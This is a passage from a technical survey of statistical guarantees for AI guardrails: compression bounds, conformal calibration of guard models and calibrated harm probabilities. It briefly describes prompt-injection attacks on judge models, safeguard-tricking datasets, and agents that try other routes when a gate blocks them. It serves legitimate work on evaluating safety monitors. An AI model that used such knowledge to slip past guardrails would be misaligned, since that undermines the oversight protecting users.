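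Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to get the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more parameters than training examples. They trained a network with 471,000 weights on 55,000 images to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then added as much random noise to the weights as the network could tolerate, since less precise weights take fewer bits to describe. The divergence was 5,144, or about 7,400 bits, which is one bit for every 63 weights. The error bound was 16.1%, compared with 50% for guessing and a measured test error of 3.4%. For a similar network trained on random labels, the divergence was about 201,000 and the bound was above 100%. So this measure, unlike the VC dimension, distinguishes a network that has learned something from one that has memorised its data. However, the 16.1%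 bound applies only to the noisy network, not to the one they first trained.

### Bounds on next-token loss

For language models, researchers usually bound the average loss per token, measured in bits. If a model assigns probability 1/2 to the token that comes next, its loss is 1 bit, and if it assigns 1/1,024, the loss is 10 bits. Guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens that GPT-2 uses gives a loss of 15.62 bits. The loss is infinite if a model assigns the next token zero probability, so researchers mix a little uniform guessing into the predictions to keep it finite.

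Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) obtained the first such bounds in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, so that all its weights depended on a much smaller set of numbers, and then compressed those numbers. The bound was 12.12 bits. They also proved that the compressed model's top guess for the next token is wrong at most 96.4% of the time, compared with more than 99.99% for a random guess. These bounds are non-vacuous but too weak to persuade anyone to use the model, and the compression made the model considerably worse.

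Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, treated each token as a data point, where the earlier paper had used whole documents. They stored each weight in about 4 bits. In natural units (one is about 1.44 bits), their bound is roughly

loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C.

C is the compressed size of the model per training token, V is the vocabulary size, and Σ reflects how much the loss varies. Compute-optimal models train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so at 4 bits per parameter C is about 0.14 regardless of model size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the penalty is at least 2.9 bits.

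Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, reduced the penalty by describing how a model learned instead of its weights. A "student" model generates numbered batches of text from a known random seed. A "teacher" that trains on real data picks a batch, and the student trains on it. Anyone who has the list of chosen numbers can replay the training and rebuild the student. When the teacher and student nearly agree, each choice takes few bits to record, so the length of the list depends on how much the student had left to learn. For compute-optimal language models, this description takes about 1 bit per parameter, which lowers the minimum penalty in the formula to about 0.9 bits. The number of bits per parameter also falls as models grow. The bound covers only the student, not the teacher. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) derives a bound from a related measure, based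 on the extra bits needed to encode the data with a model that is still learning.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, bound the loss of the original, uncompressed model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They freeze both networks, so the only remaining choice is which features to keep, and add a term to the bound for the accuracy lost in the rewriting. The bound is 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small and 13.60 bits for the larger Gemma-2B, for which random guessing has a loss of 17.97 bits.

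About 7 bits of GPT-2's 14.84-bit bound are the penalty for choosing the features, and most of that penalty is unnecessary. The chosen set contains 24,399 of the 24,576 features in the dictionary, or over 99%, and the formula for counting such sets is very loose when almost everything is included. If we count the ways to choose the 177 omitted features instead, the penalty falls to about 1.4 bits and the bound to about 9.3. The size of the set also weakens the paper's explanation that models generalise because they use a small set of features.

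### Bounds on tasks and guard models

Other papers bound performance at a task, which is closer to what a harm predictor needs. They usually start from a pretrained model and count only the description length of what it learns afterwards. The pretrained model adds nothing to this length, however large it is, because it is fixed before the new data arrive.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, bound the error of a language model when only its prompt is learned. A prompt's prior weight is the probability that a language model gives to its text. They tested the bounds on Gemini 2.0 Flash recognising hate speech, with at most 160 training examples per prompt. The best bound was 46.8%, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2%. A much longer prompt fitted the training data better, but its bound was vacuous. Madras and colleagues accept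 that 46.8% may be too high to be useful by itself.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Their method first trains a teacher, which is the model with a large add-on whose complexity is not limited. It then trains a student with only 3,984 adjustable numbers to imitate the teacher, and rounds each number to one of five values. The student's add-on compresses to between 3,400 and 8,000 bits, and the student keeps 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy is within 6 to 11 percentage points of the student's measured accuracy, and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy.

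Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, applied the method to harm predictors. They adapted five guard models from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families, which label a chatbot's responses as safe or unsafe, to four sets of labelled examples. The usual way to adapt a large model is LoRA, which trains a small add-on while leaving the original weights alone. On the largest data set, BeaverTails, the LoRA add-ons took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, which was far too complex, and their bounds were vacuous even with about 300,000 examples. Lamb and colleagues' smallest add-on for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard takes 80 bits, made up of one 2-bit number for each of the model's 32 layers and one 16-bit scale.

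With add-ons of this type, the best error bound on BeaverTails was 16.9%, for the largest Qwen3Guard model, whose test error was 16.2%. On Egida, a collection of attempts to trick a model into unsafe answers, there were only 792 training examples, and the bounds were between 36 and 40%. The best bound on the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.129 on BeaverTails, where always answering 50% would score 0.25.

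| Source | Model | Quantity | Bound | Random guessing | Version covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Bits per token | 12.12 | 15.62 | Compressed |
| Finzi and colleagues | Compute-optimal models | Bits per token | Training loss + at least 2.9 | About 15.6 | Compressed |
| Qiu and colleagues | Compute-optimal models | Bits per token | Training loss + at least 0.9 | About 15.6 | Student |
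| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | GPT-2 Small | Bits per token | 14.84 | 15.62 | Original |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | Gemma-2B | Bits per token | 13.60 | 17.97 | Original |
| Madras and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Error on hate speech | 46.8% | 50% | Original, with learned prompt |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | Average reward on database queries (−1 to 1) | At least 0.56 | 0 or below (0.04 before training) | Compressed student |
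| Lamb and colleagues | Qwen3Guard 8B | Error on BeaverTails | 16.9% | 50% | Compressed |
| Lamb and colleagues | Qwen3Guard 8B | Error on Egida | 36.0% | 50% | Compressed |

A bound for a compressed model suffices if the developers deploy that model. Lamb and colleagues intend their add-on to be deployed, though its error on BeaverTails is 2 to 7 percentage points higher than LoRA's. If the developers want to keep the original model, they can use the method of Bazinet and colleagues, who bound the error of a simple surrogate, then run both models on unlabelled cases and count how often they disagree. The original's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement. For an image classifier with a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, the resulting bound was 35% with a compressed surrogate and 28% with a PAC-Bayes one.

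All the bounds that start from a pretrained model assume that the model never saw the examples used to calculate the bound. If the examples were in its pretraining data, the model may have memorised them without adding to the description length. Lamb and colleagues say they know of no such overlap, but an outsider would find it hard to rule out if the model's training data are secret.

### Average loss and rare harms

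A bound on next-token loss barely constrains the miss rate. Suppose one token in a million shows whether a model has recognised a danger. If the model fails every time, its loss on those tokens might rise from 1 bit to 16, but its average loss would rise by only 0.000015 bits. The smallest penalty in the table is about 60,000 times as large, so a model could miss every danger without any visible effect on the bound.

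Bounds on classification error are more relevant but still weak. If half the cases in a data set are harmful, a model with an error bound of 16.9% could miss up to 34% of them. If only 1 in 10,000 cases is harmful, a model with the same bound could miss every harmful case.

Developers could apply the compression bound to harmful cases alone, so that it limits the miss rate directly. If a model misses none of its harmful training cases, developers need (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε of those cases to guarantee a miss rate of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. For Lamb and colleagues' 80-bit add-on, L(h) is 92 bits once the code also records its own length. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, developers would need about 6,700 harmful cases for this add-on and about 55 million for the smallest of the LoRA add-ons on BeaverTails, compared with 299 for a held-out test.

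A guardrail that screens a million actions a day has plenty of unlabelled cases on which to measure how often the original model and the surrogate disagree, but measuring this doesn't solve the problem. If they disagree on 1 action in 10,000, those actions could be exactly the harmful ones, and finding out would require labels.

### What a bound adds to a test

When labelled cases independent of the training data are available, a held-out test usually gives a tighter bound. Zhu and colleagues prove that the complexity term then disappears. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a tighter bound than theirs. On their 70,000 sequences, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality would be less than 0.1 bits.

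The guard models show the same thing. On Egida, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard with the tiny add-on has a simplicity bound of 38.2%. It got 14.3% of the 196 test cases wrong, which gives an exact binomial bound of about 19%. The LoRA version has no useful simplicity bound, but it got only 11.2% wrong. Its binomial bound is about 18%, even after correcting for the choice of the best of six LoRA versions on those test cases. A developer who insisted on a simplicity bound would therefore choose the less accurate model and have a weaker guarantee for it.

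Some of the tightest "simplicity" bounds are close to held-out tests. For their PAC-Bayes surrogate on CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues first trained a network on 60 or 70% of the training data and calculated the bound on data it had not seen. The divergence was only 1.6, so the second stage of training had changed the network very little. Their best result, 17.4%, came from training the surrogate on a random subset of the data and testing it on the rest, with no complexity term.

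One argument for these bounds is that labelled data are sometimes too scarce to set aside for testing. Lamb and colleagues compared a simplicity bound with a held-out bound while varying the share of training data held out. When the share was very small, the simplicity bound was tighter by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. The held-out bound became tighter once the share reached about 10%, or some 80 cases. The simplicity bound therefore saves only a little labelled data in this example, and it requires an add-on simple enough to describe in a few dozen bits. The saving would matter most for harms with only a few dozen recorded cases, but neither method can guarantee a low miss rate with so few.

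These bounds help to explain a model's performance, which a held-out test only measures. Counting parameters suggests that large networks should memorise their data and fail on anything new. Qiu and colleagues show that, at a given level of loss, larger models compress to fewer bits than smaller ones, which is consistent with their better performance on new text. They also trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Its training loss kept falling, but after about one pass through the data its description length grew fast enough to make the bound worse. A held-out test can detect this overfitting, but it does not measure how much information the model has stored about its training data.

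## Prediction sets and abstention with a fixed error rate

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, lets developers choose an error rate they can accept and then use labelled cases to find an alarm threshold that meets it. A held-out test, by contrast, measures how often a finished guardrail misses harm. Conformal prediction works with any black-box model that gives each case a score.

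### Setting the threshold by rank

Suppose a team has 500 harmful cases that it did not use to train its harm predictor, and it wants to miss at most 1% of future harmful cases. It runs the predictor on all 500, sorts the scores and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest. The guardrail then blocks every action scoring at or above that threshold.

When the next harmful case arrives, there are 501 harmful scores. If the cases were equally likely to arrive in any order, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501. The guardrail misses the new case only if its score is below the fifth-lowest of the other 500. The new score is then one of the five lowest of the 501, which has a probability of 5/501, or just under 1%. Ties can only reduce the chance of a miss, because the guardrail blocks a case whose score equals the threshold.

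In general, the team sets the threshold at the k-th lowest of n harmful scores, where k is the largest whole number for which k/(n + 1) is at most ε. Then

Pr[ a new harmful case scores below the threshold ] ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

With fewer than 99 harmful cases and an ε of 1%, k is zero and the guardrail has to block everything.

The argument needs only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases, old and new, is equally likely. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than i.i.d., as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. For example, cases drawn at random without replacement from a fixed archive are exchangeable but not independent. If attacks become subtler every month, exchangeability fails, and the newest case is more likely than the old ones to get a very low score. The argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy,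 so the guarantee holds even for a very inaccurate model.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses the same design for a robot that handles a bottle. The calibration cases are runs that ended in a spill, and a fallback controller takes over when the alarm goes off.

### An average over calibration samples

The figure of 5/501 is an average over both the new case and the calibration sample. But the team has only one calibration sample, and the threshold set from it has a fixed miss rate that may be above 1%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give the distribution of this rate over all possible samples. In the example, it is Beta(5, 496) if there are no ties. The miss rate is above 1% for about 44% of samples and above 1.8% for about 5% of them. A team whose sample gives a high miss rate keeps that rate until it recalibrates, because it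 applies the same threshold to every new action.

To be 95% confident that its own threshold misses at most 1%, the team has to use the second-lowest score. This agrees with the binomial bound, which requires 473 cases to allow one miss and 628 to allow two. The average miss rate falls to 0.4%, but false alarms increase. Risk-controlling prediction sets also give this kind of confidence about the sample in hand. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) contrasts them with methods that control only the average.

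Conformal prediction can guarantee an average miss rate of at most 1% with 99 harmful cases, whereas a held-out test with no misses needs 299 to show a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The smaller number can make conformal prediction appear to need less data than it does, because with 99 cases there is still a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 1%.

### Conformal risk control

A miss rate treats a $10 mistake and a $10,000 mistake alike. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to the expected value of any loss that has a maximum, B, and never increases as the guardrail becomes more cautious. If Lᵢ is the loss on calibration case i, the method picks the least cautious threshold for which

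(L₁ + … + Lₙ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

If the team also knew the new case's loss, it could pick the least cautious threshold that kept the average loss over all n + 1 cases at or below ε. The new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss would be at most ε. The real threshold is at least as cautious, because the team assumes the worst loss, B, for the new case. Extra caution cannot increase the loss, so the expected loss under the real threshold is also at most ε.

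Suppose a company caps payments at $10,000 and wants to lose at most $100 on average per fraudulent payment. With 500 fraudulent payments for calibration, the ones it misses may total at most $40,100. That allows four misses of $10,000 or 401 misses of $100. Because the formula includes the worst possible loss, B, covering rare catastrophes requires many more harmful cases. If B is a million times the acceptable average, the team needs at least 999,999 of them before any threshold that risks that loss can satisfy the formula.

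Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that marks polyps in medical images, aiming to miss 10% of polyp pixels on average. With 1,000 calibration images, the share missed averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

They also show that if more caution can increase the loss, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. This matters when blocking is itself dangerous, as in Pandya and colleagues' example of an agent that refuses to steer a car. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) recovers guarantees for such losses if the calibration sample is large relative to the number of settings considered.

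### Learn-then-Test

Learn-then-Test, a 2021 method, works even if the loss doesn't fall as the system becomes more cautious, and the settings it tunes don't have to be thresholds. The team lists candidate settings in advance and tests, for each one, the hypothesis that its risk is above ε. It corrects for the number of tests, for example by dividing δ by the number of candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting for which the hypothesis is rejected has a risk of at most ε, so the team can pick the most useful of these.

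*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies this to general-purpose language models prompted to answer "block" or "allow". Such a guardrail may give no score, so the paper's methods choose between prompts instead of thresholds. The simpler procedure generates 20 prompts from training data and runs each on a separate set of attacks. It keeps the prompts whose binomial bound on the miss rate is below the target, then picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless inputs. No prompt qualified in 4 of 12 experiments on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads. A second procedure rewrites prompts in response to earlier results, and uses a reusable holdout to limit how much those results reveal about the held-out attacks. It found a qualifying prompt in all 12 experiments.

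Every certified prompt met its target on new test cases, but the target miss rates were only 10, 20 or 30%, with 90% confidence. Even on the largest data set, with 903 attacks for certification, the simpler procedure could have certified a miss rate of 1% only if a prompt missed at most one attack. Jawad and colleagues also ran the second procedure on 50 random splits of that data set with a target of 20%. It certified a prompt in 49 of them, and all 49 met the target, with an average miss rate of 9%. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who keep trying until an attack succeeds.

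Other recent systems have similar aims. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) checks a safety classifier on labelled data and makes the check more conservative because the same data influence training. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives conformal bounds on the risk of harmful text from a language model and can find configurations that meet a chosen risk level.

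### Selective prediction

Conformal prediction often returns a prediction set, which contains every label the method has not ruled out. A harm predictor can have one threshold calibrated on harmful cases and another on safe ones. If an action's score rules out neither label, the set is {harmful, safe}, and the guardrail can abstain and send the action to a person.

Selective prediction starts from abstention. It bounds the error rate among the cases that the model answers, and reports the share it answers, known as coverage:

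selective error = Pr[ wrong | the model answers ].

Suppose the guardrail in the running example passes 900,000 actions a day and sends the other 100,000 to reviewers. If at most one in a million of the passed actions is harmful, the guardrail misses on average at most 0.9 of the day's 100 harmful actions. A bound on selective error, like a bound on overall error, has to be this strict to limit misses when harm is rare. Conformal calibration on harmful cases avoids this problem because it bounds the share of harmful actions that pass, however rare harm is.

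### What a weak model costs

A predictor that assigns scores at random can have a 1% miss rate if the guardrail blocks about 99% of all actions, including some 990,000 safe ones a day. Because the guarantee limits the miss rate, a weak model produces more false alarms or abstentions rather than more misses.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, had 23 language models judge 97 legitimate and 35 malicious instructions to software agents, using half the data to set the threshold. With a target miss rate of 5%, every judge had to block everything, because the half used to set the threshold held at most 18 malicious instructions. With 18, the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed without blocking everything is 1/19, or 5.3%. With a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of malicious instructions but blocked 78% of legitimate ones.

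In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) limited false alarms instead. They calibrated three older models on 2,000 legitimate emails, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, and tested them on 7,991 emails. GPT-4o returned only ten distinct scores, so very few thresholds were possible. The strictest useful threshold gave 0.1% false alarms and the next gave 1.5%, so the method used the first and missed 44% of phishing and spam. Averaging three randomised runs gave finer scores and reduced the misses to 27%.

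| Source | Task and model | Calibration cases | Guarantee | Measured rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jawad and colleagues | Planted instructions, GPT-5.4-mini | 903 harmful | Misses ≤ 10%, 90% confidence | 1% | 22% of harmless inputs blocked |
| Jawad and colleagues | Planted instructions, GPT-5.4-mini | 903 harmful | Misses ≤ 30%, 90% confidence | 18% | 11% of harmless inputs blocked |
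| Jawad and colleagues | Direct attacks, GPT-5.4-mini | 149 harmful | Misses ≤ 10%, 90% confidence | 4% | 6% of harmless inputs blocked |
| Ray | Agent instructions, Gemma-2-9B | 17 or 18 harmful | Misses ≤ 10% on average | 1% | 78% of legitimate instructions blocked |
| Bista and colleagues | Email, fine-tuned BERT | 2,000 legitimate | False alarms ≤ 1% on average | 0.6% | 0.5% of phishing and spam missed |
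| Bista and colleagues | Email, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2,000 legitimate | False alarms ≤ 1% on average | 0.8% | 12.5% of phishing and spam missed |
| Bista and colleagues | Email, GPT-4o | 2,000 legitimate | False alarms ≤ 1% on average | 0.1% | 43.6% of phishing and spam missed |

A guardrail can also change the cases it receives. Ray ran an agent on 389 tasks with and without gates that blocked suspicious actions. For one gate, 29 attacks succeeded only when it was absent, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. A blocked agent may try something else, so harmful actions collected without a guardrail may not be exchangeable with those that occur once it is running.

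### Why no method can cover each individual case

All these guarantees average over different kinds of harm. Suppose 1 in 200 harmful actions deletes a backup and the rest are misdirected payments, and the predictor gives every deletion a lower score than any payment. A sample of 500 harmful cases contains 2.5 deletions on average. In 89% of samples there are at most four deletions, so the fifth-lowest score belongs to a payment and the guardrail misses every deletion. The overall miss rate is still about 1%, as guaranteed.

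Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that without assumptions about the distribution, no useful method can guarantee that the guardrail misses at most 1% of harm for every exact combination of an action's features. This holds when features vary continuously and no exact case recurs. For numerical predictions, the guarantee would require prediction ranges that are infinitely wide on average.

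A version of the argument applies to guardrails. It compares two worlds that differ only in a small region of possible actions, which makes up one millionth of traffic. Actions in the region are all safe in the first world and all harmful in the second. At least 99.95% of samples of 500 actions contain none from the region, so the two worlds nearly always produce the same data. The guardrail must block actions in the region at least 99% of the time in the second world, so it must do so at least 98.95% of the time in the first. Smaller regions bring this bound as close to 99% as we like. Since the argument applies everywhere, the guardrail has to block at least 99% of safe actions.

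Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether it helps to protect only groups above a certain size. A crude way to do this is to lower the overall miss rate. If that rate is at most 0.01%, no group that makes up 1% of harmful cases can have a miss rate above 1%, even if it contains all the misses. But this requires at least 9,999 harmful cases and a far more cautious threshold. Barber and colleagues proved that no method does much better if it must protect every group of that size. For numerical predictions with these figures, the predicted ranges must be, on average, at least 99% as wide as the narrowest ranges that would achieve 99.99% coverage overall.

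Protecting every group is difficult because the groups include ones nobody would think to name. If we replace the true distribution with an enormous finite list of cases drawn from it, a sample from the list looks just like a sample from the original. No two cases on the list have the same features, so whichever cases have surprising outcomes, some group defined by features alone contains exactly those cases. A method that protects every group therefore has to allow for surprising outcomes everywhere.

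Calibrating a separate threshold for each group can protect a few groups chosen in advance. Calibration theory extends this to many overlapping groups. In the backup example, collecting the minimum of 99 deletions would take about 19,800 harmful actions, or 198 days of traffic, and somebody would have to know that deletions needed their own group. Another option is to assume smoothness, meaning that similar cases have similar outcomes. Barber and colleagues note that methods based on this kind of assumption can achieve coverage for individual cases as the sample grows without limit. For an opaque network, a measure of similarity is hard to justify, since two commands that differ by one character can have very different effects.

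A similar problem arises when predicting a probability instead of a set. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites impossibility results for inferring the average outcome given a case's exact features. If harm is coded as 1 and no harm as 0, that average is the probability of harm.

### Thresholds that follow drifting data

When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one archive and tested it on another, its false-alarm rate was 2.1% instead of the intended 1%. They suggest adaptive conformal methods, among others, for when such a change persists. The basic version, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the threshold after each outcome.

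For a guardrail, let ε_t be the working target when the t-th harmful case arrives. The threshold is set so that a share ε_t of recent harmful scores lies below it, and the guardrail blocks everything if ε_t is zero or negative. After each harmful case,

ε_(t+1) = ε_t + γ(ε − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and γ is a small step size. A miss makes the guardrail more cautious, and each catch relaxes it slightly. If we add up the updates over T harmful cases, everything cancels except the first and last working targets. The working target can never fall below −γ, because the guardrail cannot miss anything while it blocks everything. So

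share of harmful cases missed ≤ ε + (ε₁ + γ)/(γT).

If ε and ε₁ are both 1% and γ is 0.005, the bound is 1% + 3/T. That allows at most 4 misses in the first 100 harmful cases and 368 in the first 36,500, a year's worth in the running example. The bound holds with certainty for any sequence of cases, including one chosen by an attacker.

However, the bound covers only the running average, not the next case. A guardrail that did not use its scores, but blocked everything for 99 harmful cases and then passed everything until it had missed one, would also average a 1% miss rate. The corrections can also be drastic. With these settings, three misses at the start would make the guardrail block everything until it had caught nearly 100 more harmful actions, which would take about a day.

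The method also requires feedback on every harmful case, caught or missed, but a blocked action never produces the harm that would confirm the prediction. If a miss goes unnoticed, the threshold doesn't tighten, and if the miss results in a poisoned reservoir, tightening the threshold afterwards is too late to prevent the harm.

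## Calibrated probabilities of harm

Conformal prediction limits how often a guardrail misses harm, but it doesn't turn the model's scores into probabilities. If a guardrail blocks actions whose predicted probability of harm exceeds 1%, the predictions need to be calibrated. This means that among the actions to which the model assigns probability v, a share v turn out to be harmful. Writing h(x) for the prediction on action x, calibration requires

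Pr[ harm | h(x) = v ] = v

for every value v that the model returns.

Suppose the guardrail releases an action only if h(x) is at most t. Among released actions with prediction v, a share v are harmful, and v is at most t. The share of harmful actions among all released ones is a weighted average of these values, so

Pr[ harm | released ] ≤ t.

This assumes that acting on the predictions doesn't change the outcomes they predict. Operators can check the bound from released actions alone, without knowing what the blocked ones would have done.

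In the running example of a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, a threshold of 1% guarantees nothing useful, because only 0.01% of released actions would be harmful even if the guardrail released everything. To allow at most one miss a day on average, the threshold has to be one in a million.

A model that gives every action a probability of 1 in 10,000 is perfectly calibrated in this example, although it doesn't distinguish safe actions from harmful ones. The guardrail releases all 100 harmful actions if the threshold is 1% and blocks everything if the threshold is one in a million, and the bound holds in both cases.

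### Discrimination and scoring rules

The constant model lacks discrimination, which is the ability to give harmful actions higher probabilities than safe ones. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, counting ties as half. The constant model's AUROC is 50%, the same as guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores. Dividing every probability from a good model by 100 leaves its AUROC unchanged, but a guardrail with a 1% threshold would then release actions that have a 50% chance of doing harm.

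The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between prediction and outcome:

ECE = Σ Pr[h(x) = v] · | v − Pr[harm | h(x) = v] |, summing over the values v.

When harm is rare, a model can have a very low ECE without being able to detect any harmful actions. In the running example, a model that gives every action a zero probability of harm has an ECE of 0.01%.

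A proper scoring rule rewards calibration and discrimination together. It gives each prediction a penalty that is lowest on average when the forecaster reports the true probability. The Brier score is one such rule. If the true probability is q and the model reports p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q. Averaged over many actions, the Brier score splits into a term for miscalibration and a term that shrinks as the model separates harmful actions from safe ones. But it hardly reacts to errors near zero. The constant model scores 0.00009999 and the model that always says zero scores 0.0001.

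The logarithmic score is much stricter. When harm occurs, its penalty is ln(1/p), where p is the predicted probability of harm, so the always-zero model receives an infinite penalty at the first harmful action. For probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, Parulekar and Liu propose a proper scoring rule that stays finite at zero, measures errors roughly by the ratio of predicted to true probability, and can penalise underestimates more heavily. Weighting events of different rarity fairly under this rule requires their true probabilities, which are available for a small language model that researchers can run billions of times, but not for real harms.

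### Multicalibration

A calibrated model can still be wrong about an identifiable kind of action. Suppose it assigns a 0.5% probability of harm to each of 10,000 actions a day, and 50 of them are harmful, which matches the prediction. But 1,000 of the actions are payments to new accounts, and 32 of those are harmful. The harm rate is therefore 3.2% for these payments and 0.2% for the other 9,000 actions. A guardrail with a 1% threshold allows all 10,000 actions, including the payments, because the model assigns each one a probability of 0.5%.

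Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration to prevent this. Their concern was discrimination in the ordinary sense, such as a lender's model that gives everyone in a poor community the same low score. A predictor is α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups if, within every group S,

| v − average true probability among members of S with prediction v | ≤ α

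for every v, ignoring at most a share α of each group. The groups can overlap, and there can be a great many of them. One collection might contain every group that some combination of four attributes picks out.

The algorithm can start from any predictor, though the original version starts by predicting 50% for everyone. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow bins.
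2. For each group and each bin, find the group's members whose predictions fall in that bin. Skip the set if it is too small.
3. Compare the set's average prediction with its observed rate of harm.
4. If the gap is too large, add the difference to every prediction in the set, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat until no set needs correcting, then replace the predictions in each bin by their average.

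In the example, step 4 raises the predictions for payments to new accounts from 0.5% to 3.2%, and the guardrail starts to block them.

The procedure eventually stops, even though groups overlap and correcting one can make another less calibrated. The proof uses the sum of squared differences between the predictions and the true probabilities. If the predictions in a set of m cases are too low by g on average, adding g to each lowers this sum by g²m. Every correction involves a gap and a set above some minimum size, so each lowers the sum by at least a fixed amount. The sum can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. The same argument shows that multicalibration loses almost no accuracy, since each correction brings the predictions closer to the truth overall.

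The algorithm chooses which sets to examine after seeing earlier results, so it may fit chance patterns in the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by adding noise, a technique from differential privacy that the reusable holdout also uses. The number of examples they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million doubles it. Greater precision requires many more examples, since halving α multiplies their bound by about 45.

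Later algorithms need less data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures the error by ECE, weighting each group by its share of all cases. It shows that reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε³ examples when the number of groups grows as ε shrinks, and that no method can do better in the worst case. Plain calibration takes about 1/ε², because the learner can estimate the overall rate and predict that for everyone. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an ε of 1% requires 10,000 examples for calibration and a million for multicalibration.

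But an ε of 1% is too loose for the payments example. Payments to new accounts make up 0.1% of traffic and their predictions are off by 2.7 percentage points, so they contribute an error of 0.0027%. By the worst-case formula, an ε that small requires about 5 × 10¹³ examples. The real requirement may be much lower, because rare outcomes vary less than the worst case allows for. A few days of labelled payments are enough if somebody thinks to check payments to new accounts separately.

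A buyer may also struggle to check somebody else's predictor. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) proves that for some collections of groups, estimating a given predictor's multicalibration error is NP-hard, even though learning a multicalibrated predictor from scratch is feasible. The buyer can instead estimate the error under a stricter definition, swap multicalibration. Because this error is never smaller than the ordinary error, a low estimate is evidence that the ordinary error is low too. The ordinary error may still be low when the estimate is high.

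### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask what would count as refuting a predictor. They imagine two data sets. One contains real cases with their real outcomes. The other contains real cases with outcomes that the predictor generates, so that an action with a predicted probability of 3% is "harmful" with probability 3%. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if no test in a chosen family can tell the two apart. For every test A,

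| Pr[A accepts a real case and outcome] − Pr[A accepts a real case and simulated outcome] | ≤ ε.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what the tests can use. The weakest tests use only the case and the outcome. Tests at the next level also use the prediction, and the guarantee they give is equivalent to multicalibration for a closely related collection of groups. Stronger tests can also query the predictor on any other case, and the strongest have access to its code.

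The guarantee lets people make decisions without seeing inside the model. If the family of tests includes one that accepts when the guardrail releases an action and harm follows, the operator can use the model's probabilities to estimate how often the guardrail will let harm through. The true rate will then be within ε of the estimate.

Predictors that withstand the two strongest kinds of test exist, but Dwork and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about computation, that their size can't always be bounded by a polynomial in the size of the tests and 1/ε. They take this as a scientific argument for letting auditors query a risk-prediction algorithm directly, rather than giving them only its past predictions.

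Rare harm is again a hard case, because ε has to be well below the rate of harm to be useful. If 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, a model that always predicts zero probability of harm generates data that differ from the real data in only 1 case in 10,000. With an ε of 0.01%, that model passes every possible test, including tests that use its code.

### Omniprediction

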